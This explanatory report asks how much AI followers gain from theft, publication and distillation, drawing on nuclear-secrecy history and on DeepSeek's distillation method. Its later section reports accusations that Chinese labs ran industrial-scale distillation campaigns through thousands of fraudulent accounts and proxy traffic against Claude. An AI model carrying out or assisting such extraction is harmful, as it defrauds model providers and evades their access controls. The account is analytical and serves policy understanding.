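In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV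 Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

Ding is pursuing an appeal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding's convictions establish that he took the files, but not that anyone used them to train a better model, which prosecutors didn't need to prove. Even if Zhisuan had learned exactly how Google connects its chips, it might have had no way to manufacture them, and American export controls limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies could buy instead. The software and the general approach to running a huge cluster might have been more useful, but only to a company that had one.

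### Weights, methods and staff

How much a follower gains depends on what it obtains. Ding took methods and designs, which are worth much less to a follower at first than a finished model.

| What the follower obtains | What it can do at once | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Run and adapt the leader's finished model | Computing power to run it, and a way to build the next one |
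| Methods, such as code and training recipes | Skip experiments that the leader has already tried | Computing power, data, its own training run and people who can make the methods work |
| Experienced staff | Ask them about problems that nobody wrote down | Computing power, data and money |

Stolen weights are the only item in the table that would let a follower skip the training run. A thief could have the leader's model within days, without the roughly three months of training that Epoch AI's hypothetical follower needed. But the thief could learn little from the weights alone about how the leader trained them, so it would fall behind again when the leader released its next model, unless it could steal that one too or learn from the first stolen model's outputs.

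Methods and staff take longer to produce results, but they can help with every later model. They also depend on each other, because someone who has run large training jobs can tell which of a thousand stolen files matter. For a laboratory that already has good researchers and enough chips, a single hint about which approach worked may be more useful than Ding's entire collection. Such a hint is also almost impossible to trace, because an engineer can pass it on in conversation.

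There appears to be no public estimate of how much time theft has saved any AI developer. An estimate would require the follower's internal records, to show which problems it had yet to solve when it received the stolen material, and companies have good reason to keep those records private. Historians gained access to the Stasi's files only because the East German state collapsed.

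## What does a follower gain from published methods?

Published methods save a follower from having to find out which approach works, but the follower still has to carry it out. For an atomic bomb, that means building reactors, and for a language model, it can mean a training run costing millions of dollars. AI companies that release a model's weights remove much of this work too, because followers get the trained model itself.

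### Szilard asks Joliot to keep quiet

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that the uranium nucleus can split. They did not yet know whether each fission released more than one neutron, which might make a chain reaction possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that a chain reaction would lead to bombs. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to keep the answer from certain governments.

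In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs how the plan failed. Szilard's letter mentioned only a remote possibility that he would send a cable some weeks later. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing and asked their journal to hold back their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a better proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them.

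Joliot's group refused. They doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had thought up. They also worried that losing the credit would cost them money for research on nuclear power. And they had read that the American press had already reported neutrons from uranium, though these were a different kind that couldn't sustain a chain reaction. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

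Governments soon heard about the publication. The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and two separate groups of scientists wrote to the German authorities. Weart thinks the news may also have prompted Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. None of these scientists could yet tell a government how to build a bomb, so the publication did more to start official research than to shorten it.

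Keeping quiet might have delayed those letters. Weart found only one other group, Fermi and Szilard's, doing a similar experiment at the time. But German physicists already knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves, so the delay might have been short.

### The graphite result that Fermi kept secret

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. By that summer a committee of physicists was vetting American papers on fission, without any government order. In 1942 Flerov,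 who was in the Soviet Union, noticed the resulting lack of American publications on fission.

In January 1941 physicists in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption in German graphite. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), Germany then gave up on graphite as a moderator and had to rely on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted. Weart suggests that the American figure, if published, might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

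Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the German physicists rejected graphite for good reasons. They corrected the wartime measurements using modern data. The results are in millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron:

| Material | Absorption, corrected |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 millibarns |
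| Graphite made for Fermi's first reactor | 4.1 millibarns |
| German graphite from Siemens | 7.7 millibarns |

Walther Bothe, who led the German experiment, overestimated the neutron absorption by about 20%, but the Americans made the same error. The main problem was that his graphite contained far more boron than theirs, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers could use an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940 and was turning to poorer material made from coal.

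The Germans would have learned from Fermi's result that carbon itself was suitable and that something in their graphite was not. But Heisenberg had already predicted almost the same value in 1939, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in 1941. When the army rejected graphite in February 1942, it knew about the boron and thought nobody could make purer carbon in practice. With an earlier warning, Germany might have started looking for purer carbon sooner, but it would still have needed many tons of it.

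This is a strong reply to Weart about Germany, but the poor quality of German coke doesn't explain why Soviet and British scientists also neglected graphite at first.

### The official history of the bomb

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the United States published the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of how it had built the bomb. The report described the work at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Museum. It also identified which methods of producing fissile material had worked, which readers couldn't have learned from the explosion.

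Smyth explains in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that, after years of extreme secrecy, people on both sides of the secrecy argument wanted the report published. Some thought citizens needed the facts to decide what to do about atomic weapons. The officials responsible for secrecy expected leaks because so many people had worked on the project, and they wanted an official account to mark the limit of what anyone could reveal.

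In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin said that censors would release information about the atomic bomb only if a well-equipped laboratory could work it out for itself within one to two years. By the censors' estimate, a single item could therefore save up to two years of laboratory work. The saving on the whole bomb would be smaller, since teams on a large project work on many problems at once.

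Smyth left out the design of the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge. He also left out the fact that xenon, which forms inside a running reactor, absorbs so many neutrons that it nearly stopped the Hanford plant. But the Army's first printing included a sentence about an unforeseen effect of this general kind that had nearly prevented the reactors from operating. Someone removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published a month later. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it, word for word, in the Russian translation. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, so the deletion may have drawn their attention to the secret.

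That translation, *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946), came from a Moscow publisher of railway books. Gordin says it was very widely distributed, and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn later wrote that he had read a copy in a labour camp. According to Gordin, open sources gave the Soviet project most of the general information it needed, such as how many plants to build and in what order to run the processes. Beria let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see the spies' papers, but engineers and factory workers could read Smyth. This gave the public book an advantage over even very good stolen documents, because the project needed to train a huge workforce.

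Szilard said the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (quoted in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011). Smyth thought that neither his report nor espionage had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He considered the effect impossible to estimate, and didn't think it important whether continued secrecy would have delayed other countries by a few months "or even a year or two". But by most estimates, the spies saved the Soviet project about a year or two. The, time saved by the report and by espionage also overlaps, because Moscow could learn some of the same facts from either source. Neither could supply the uranium that the Soviet project was short of.

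### Three physicists design a bomb

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether physicists without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the experiment.

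The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team had to produce a credible design for a weapon that, in small numbers, would give a small country real influence abroad. They could use the laboratory's computers but could consult only unclassified literature. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression.

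The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it lasted from May 1964 to April 1967. The team completed a first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work.

The participants in the experiment could have finished much sooner with a simple uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the experiment remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

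Most of the official conclusions are still secret, but a State Department notice from 1967 describes the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapons designer, told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

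Nobody built the design, and the team didn't have to obtain any plutonium. The laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred employees. Since three people could produce the design, a real country would probably spend most of its time and money on getting the plutonium and turning drawings into working parts.

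The experiment is also weaker evidence about published bomb secrets than it may seem. Dobson and his colleagues knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could use two decades of ordinary research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. No comparison team worked without that knowledge. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The team thought its atomic bomb was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

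### Copying GPT-2, GPT-3 and R1

Developers of language models have published very different amounts, and followers have taken from two months to almost two years to copy them.

| Original model | What its developer first published | A follower's version | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and a much smaller version | A full-size copy by two Brown University graduates, August 2019 | 6 months |
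| GPT-3, May 2020 | A paper | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| R1, January 2025 | A paper and the full weights | DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, March 2025 | 2 months |

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, then released larger versions in stages. Before the full model came out in November 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and trained their own full-size model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Because OpenAI had published its method, withholding the weights kept a comparable model from the public for only about six months.

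The GPT-3 paper was also detailed, but followers still needed their own compute and expertise, which Cottier ranked as the main obstacles. DeepMind had plenty of both, which helps explain why it finished Gopher much sooner than Meta released OPT-175B, though it published nothing about Gopher until December 2021.

When Meta released OPT-175B, it went further than OpenAI by also publishing its training code and a logbook of what went wrong, including hardware failures that forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Researchers usually leave these problems out of papers. A follower can get from a logbook some of the tacit knowledge it would otherwise have to gain by making the same mistakes.

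DeepSeek used a surprisingly simple method to train R1. It gave a language model problems with checkable answers, rewarded it for correct ones and let it develop its own way of reasoning. Four days after the release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a similar effect in a small model playing a number game, for less than $30 in computing costs.

The DAPO team tried the recipe on a harder task, a competition mathematics exam. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 for a medium-sized model trained this way. The DAPO team started from the same base model, followed the published method and scored only 30. They reached 50 after working out four improvements of their own, and concluded that DeepSeek had probably left out important details. With DeepSeek's paper, they didn't have to invent the approach, but they still needed skilled researchers to make it work. They were also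 training a smaller model than R1, which is much easier than building another R1.

### Giving away the model

The DAPO team could work so quickly partly because it started from an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It didn't have to train a language model from scratch, which is usually the most expensive step. A team copying GPT-3 in 2020 had no comparable model to start from.

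A follower that downloads published weights can skip the training run, just as it could with stolen weights, but it learns little about how to build the next model. Unlike stolen weights, published weights are available to everyone at once. The developer can't take them back once others have copied them.

DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the full training code for R1, so Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to reconstruct them.

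### Should developers publish?

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term. More people can use the technology, usually at a lower price, and researchers can build on each other's work. His main worry is that openness could shrink the leader's advantage in the final stage of a race to build very powerful AI.

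A laboratory that is 12 months ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. But if its published methods have cut the lead to four months, the same tests would let a rival overtake it. Bostrom therefore thinks that publishing safety techniques is probably beneficial on balance, while publishing everything about capabilities may make the race more dangerous.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. In computer security, publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm because the manufacturer can fix it. They warn against simply applying this norm of publishing flaws to AI, since people's susceptibility to a convincing fake is harder to fix than software. But they think it matters whether the misuser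 would have discovered or obtained the knowledge anyway. If so, secrecy prevents little harm and may deprive defenders of something useful.

Their paper is about misuse, but its reasoning also applies to competition between laboratories. Publication speeds up a rival only if the rival can use the method and would otherwise have learned it later. Large AI laboratories have the researchers and computers to use a published training method, so publication may help a leader's closest competitors far more than it helps a criminal.

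### Leading laboratories publish less

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the details of its training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important work on generative AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which compares how much companies disclose about their models, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The criteria had also changed, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

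Chinese developers now give away much of what the leaders keep secret. RedMonk's 2026 survey, *Open and Closed*, counted 42 American models, 64% of them closed, and 17 Chinese models, all available to download. These releases can help other followers even when the leader publishes nothing.

Secrecy about methods hasn't kept open models from catching up on standard tests. RedMonk found that open models took 13 to 18 months to match GPT-4 on three older tests, but at most seven months to match its successor, GPT-4o. OpenAI hadn't published its methods for either model. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, and models had nearly reached the maximum on some of the tests, so the real gap may have closed more slowly. Rivals could also learn from former employees and from the models' outputs. Open models might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI had published everything.

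## How does model distillation work, and how much ability does it transfer?

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Experiments show that a capable student can learn most of the teacher's skill at the kind of problem it trains on. It improves less reliably in other subjects, and copying alone rarely makes it better than its teacher.

### From prompts to a trained student

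Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. DeepSeek chose the prompts, mostly mathematics and programming problems whose answers it could check.
2. It had the teacher answer each problem several times and write out its reasoning.
3. It discarded wrong answers, along with reasoning that was hard to read or mixed several languages.
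4. It trained each student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

DeepSeek ended up with 804,745 examples, averaging more than 5,000 tokens each. The student models were open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, so they could already process and generate text. Toner points out that distillation can't copy a whole model.

### Copying probabilities or copying text

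*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the original method, used with programs that recognise images and speech. The teacher gives a probability to every possible answer, and the student learns to copy all of these probabilities. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. From these differences the student learns which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

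These probabilities are often too small to affect the training. A handwritten 2 might have a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Hinton and his colleagues therefore raised the "temperature", T, in the formula that turns the teacher's score z for each answer i into a probability:

probability of i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is normally 1. At T = 20, which they used for digits, the same image gets about 54% for 2, 27% for 3 and 19% for 7, if we ignore the other digits. The student can now easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

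On a digit-recognition test, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely.

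A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the same method works for text. If p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's, the student can learn by minimising one of two quantities:

- to match the full probabilities: −Σ p log q, summed over all possible tokens;
- to imitate the text: −log q for the one token that the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose that after "The cat slept on the", the teacher gives "sofa" 60%, "bed" 30% and "roof" 10%. With the first objective, the student learns from all three probabilities in one example. With the second, it gets only "sofa" and trains as if that were the only correct word. It could eventually learn the proportions from many more samples, but a 5,000-token answer has a separate set of probabilities to learn for each token.

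An outsider normally has to use the second objective. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that customers of a commercial model can't see its next-token probabilities. A developer that owns the teacher, or downloads an open-weight one, can use either objective. It can also let the student write its own answers and use the teacher's probabilities to correct them token by token, which researchers call on-policy distillation.

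### Why the working matters

A student that sees only final answers can learn the wrong rule. Suppose the question is the area of a rectangle measuring 3 metres by 6, and the teacher answers "18". The student could get the same number by adding up the four sides. If it learns that rule, it will also answer 18 for a rectangle of 4 by 5, whose area is 20. The worked solution "3 × 6 = 18" rules out this mistake at once, while a student that sees only the answer needs more examples to rule it out.

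A student model has many more chances to go wrong on a long problem, and the teacher's written reasoning corrects it at each of them. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports an experiment in which distillation without this reasoning was only 46% as effective on a set of mathematics problems.

### Why copying can be cheaper than trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a solution before it can learn from it. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. DeepSeek gave its models 16 attempts at each question, so the chance of solving such a problem even once is under 2%. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score, and the model learns almost nothing from the question. In distillation, a teacher model's solution would show it all ten steps.

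Copying can also make later reinforcement learning more productive. If it raises the model's chance of getting each step right from 50% to 80%, at least one of the 16 attempts will succeed about 84% of the time. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains in general terms that a model that has first imitated good solutions can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns from harder ones.

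DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of how much computing time distillation saves. It used about 101,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, and only 5,000 on producing the 800,000 examples. The second figure leaves out the time needed to train the students, and DeepSeek could produce the examples only because it had already trained a teacher.

### DeepSeek's direct comparison

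DeepSeek tested both methods on the same model, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. (A base model has learned to imitate text but has had no further training.) One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 answers per step, or over five million answers in all. The other copy only imitated the 800,000 examples. The answers with reasoning came from an unfinished version of R1, so the table gives that version's scores too:

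| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion model after its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Same base model after distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Unfinished R1, the teacher | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test. It closed about 95% of the gap between that model and the teacher in mathematics, 73% in programming and 45% in science. The science result may be weaker because only about 10,000 of the training examples came from science and engineering. A smaller model may also be able to store fewer facts.

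A better training recipe might have narrowed the difference, but the DAPO team's improved recipe took the same base model to only 50% on AIME.

Reinforcement learning is still needed, since R1 acquired most of its skill that way. DeepSeek also applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the model couldn't have picked up o1's style of reasoning from the internet. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's standard version. A follower without a reasoning model to copy could still have made progress, though probably more slowly.

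### Students that copied ChatGPT's style

In 2023 the evidence that copying works looked much weaker. Gudibande and his colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

But tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving showed little or no improvement over the untrained student, and sometimes a decline, even when the researchers added more training examples. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style. One explained a technical method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. The raters often missed such errors. Starting from a larger base model helped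 much more than adding examples.

The same researchers got better results on a narrow task. They trained a model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of one factual test, and the model's score on that test quickly approached ChatGPT's.

R1's students don't really contradict these results. About three-quarters of their examples came from mathematics and programming, so DeepSeek was imitating a narrow range of skills. It also used nearly 30 times as many tokens as the largest experiment of 2023, checked the answers and started from better base models. And its examples contained long reasoning, whereas most of ChatGPT's conversations contained only the kind of answer a customer sees. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) found that training on long chains of mathematical reasoning consistently improved other kinds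 of reasoning, while training on short ones helped little or not at all.

### How many examples does a student need?

Some researchers have got good results from very few examples. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), summarising earlier work, says that small, high-quality sets are often enough. But in *NaturalThoughts* (2025), students were still improving at 500,000 examples on tests that required both knowledge and reasoning.

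Both findings could be right if students learn two different things. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy (how often a model gets a problem right) from capability (which problems it can solve at all given many attempts). Students that learned only a teacher's way of reasoning became more accurate but no more capable. Their capability improved only when the teacher also supplied new knowledge. A few examples may be enough to teach a habit such as checking one's work, but they can't contain many facts.

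The choice of examples matters as well as the number. *NaturalThoughts* used the same teacher and 70-billion-parameter student as DeepSeek, but only 100,000 examples, about an eighth as many. Its trained student scored higher than DeepSeek's on three tests of science and general knowledge.

### Skills outside the training prompts

Gains in one subject don't reliably spread to others. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), increasing the number of chemistry examples from 50,000 to 360,000 raised the student's score on the trained task from 19.3 to 32.5. Its scores on related tasks hardly changed, and it got slightly worse in other fields.

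On-policy distillation seems to spread skills further. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), students trained only on mathematics also improved in science, although their score on one test of research problems rose from 1.7 to only 5.0. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students improved at mathematics even when they practiced only on programming or science questions. The relationship between the teacher's and the student's earlier training could matter more than the subject of the questions. A follower copying a rival can choose the questions but not how the rival trained the teacher, and it normally lacks the probabilities that on-policy distillation uses.

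Small students have the most trouble. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that training on written reasoning reliably helps only students with about 7 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones tend to produce long, wrong answers. In one *SimOPD* (2026) test, an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student by several on-policy methods. The student's average mathematics score rose from 4.4% to between 10.5% and 16.9%, compared with the teacher's 35%. In programming, the student gained less than two points and stayed about 29 points behind the teacher.

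The highest-scoring model isn't always the best teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, one of which its developers had encouraged to reason more briefly. Their students differed noticeably, and according to the paper, very terse reasoning is hard for a small model to reproduce.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes the teacher's performance as an upper limit on the student's. A student that only imitates its teacher has no obvious way to solve problems the teacher never solves.

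Filtering a teacher's answers can let the student do slightly better than the teacher. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student never trains on the incorrect ones. This seems to have happened during DeepSeek's development of R1. DeepSeek retrained its large base model on the 800,000 examples, and the result scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for the unfinished R1 that had written the reasoning. However, that difference is only about one problem on a 30-problem exam, the retrained model did slightly worse on an easier mathematics test, and it was as large as its teacher.

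To get further ahead, a follower has to add work of its own. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on its six small student models after distillation, but thought that doing so could have improved them substantially. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the newsletter writer natolambert calls training on a stronger model's answers the start of a long process that continues with more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks copying helps most when a developer enters a field where the leader is far ahead. Epoch AI likewise treats training on rivals' outputs mainly as a way to catch up, although a developer that has caught up may find it easier to overtake later.

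Leaders also benefit from distillation. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), developers use it to compress their large models and to merge several models, each trained by reinforcement learning, into one. Because the models are their own, they can use the teacher's full probabilities, so a follower that distils a rival's text doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

No one has yet measured how much distillation adds to a frontier model. According to CNAS, a proper experiment would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts also lack the developer's base model and data. Controlled experiments so far have mostly used much smaller student models and problems with checkable answers, and solving such problems is probably the easiest kind of skill to copy.

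## How much of Chinese AI progress depends on American models?

Chinese developers almost certainly train their models on the outputs of American models at a very large scale, a practice called distillation. Two rough estimates suggest that without it, Chinese models would be about twice as far behind the American frontier as they are now. Some people who train language models professionally think distillation matters much less than these estimates imply.

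### The disclosures

American officials began accusing DeepSeek in the month it released R1. In January 2025, David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one request and the model's reply.) Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

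Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime, but gave no count for SenseTime and no new count for MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
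|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

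NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the strongest claim, also in September. It accused six companies of running such campaigns and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models. It also said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Parts of the agencies' evidence look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of the two Chinese models. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, an accusation the White House science adviser had made in July. Anthropic's September report describes an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable,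 but none by Moonshot. The government may have had other sources.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. It also reports that Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

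These documents show that the practice is common and openly discussed, but the projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes. Outsiders have to rely on the accusers for the large numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

The Hindustan Times reports that some Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests deliberate distillation, but the internet is now full of text written by chatbots, so a model could also learn to do this from ordinary web text.

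### What the accused reply, and what the accusers want

Chinese officials have defended distillation in general but haven't answered the specific charges. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting if a case amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who described the talks to Reuters. Alibaba and two Chinese government bodies didn't respond to Reuters' questions. One person familiar with the matter said Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins.

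Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way of spreading cheap AI through manufacturing, but found no government document instructing companies to distil American models.

Chinese academics have answered more directly. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft and a security threat. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that such beliefs are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

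The accusers have something to gain. American companies need customers to pay for expensive models rather than use cheap imitations. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling chips to China. In its February post, it defends these by arguing that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed, when much of that progress comes from distilling American models. This argument is more convincing if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation.

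Many of the sceptics have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Some of the best technical critics work for developers that themselves train on the outputs of other companies' models.

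None of this casts doubt on the basic accusation that Chinese companies distill American models. Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, told the Senate that there was strong evidence they do. Even the people close to Chinese developers who spoke to Reuters disputed only how much distillation mattered.

### Why counting exchanges doesn't measure the benefit

Adding the counts together would double-count some exchanges, because the 28.8 million in Anthropic's June accusation overlap with the 151 million in September. The counts also cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's roughly 1.6 million, though its total was much smaller.

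An exchange can be a one-line answer or a long programming session. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helps build open models, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. By comparison, Lambert's own team used 20 billion tokens of examples for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. But the NSA, CISA and FBI write only of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which would suggest closer to a thousand tokens per exchange.

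Many exchanges also don't teach the student model anything. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, though Moonshot kept at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, which may help a model satisfy censors but doesn't improve its mathematics.

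American models can also help Chinese labs in ways other than distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop practice tasks for its own reinforcement learning and to research new model designs. This is similar to the help a good engineer would provide, and its benefits could last longer than those of any set of copied answers.

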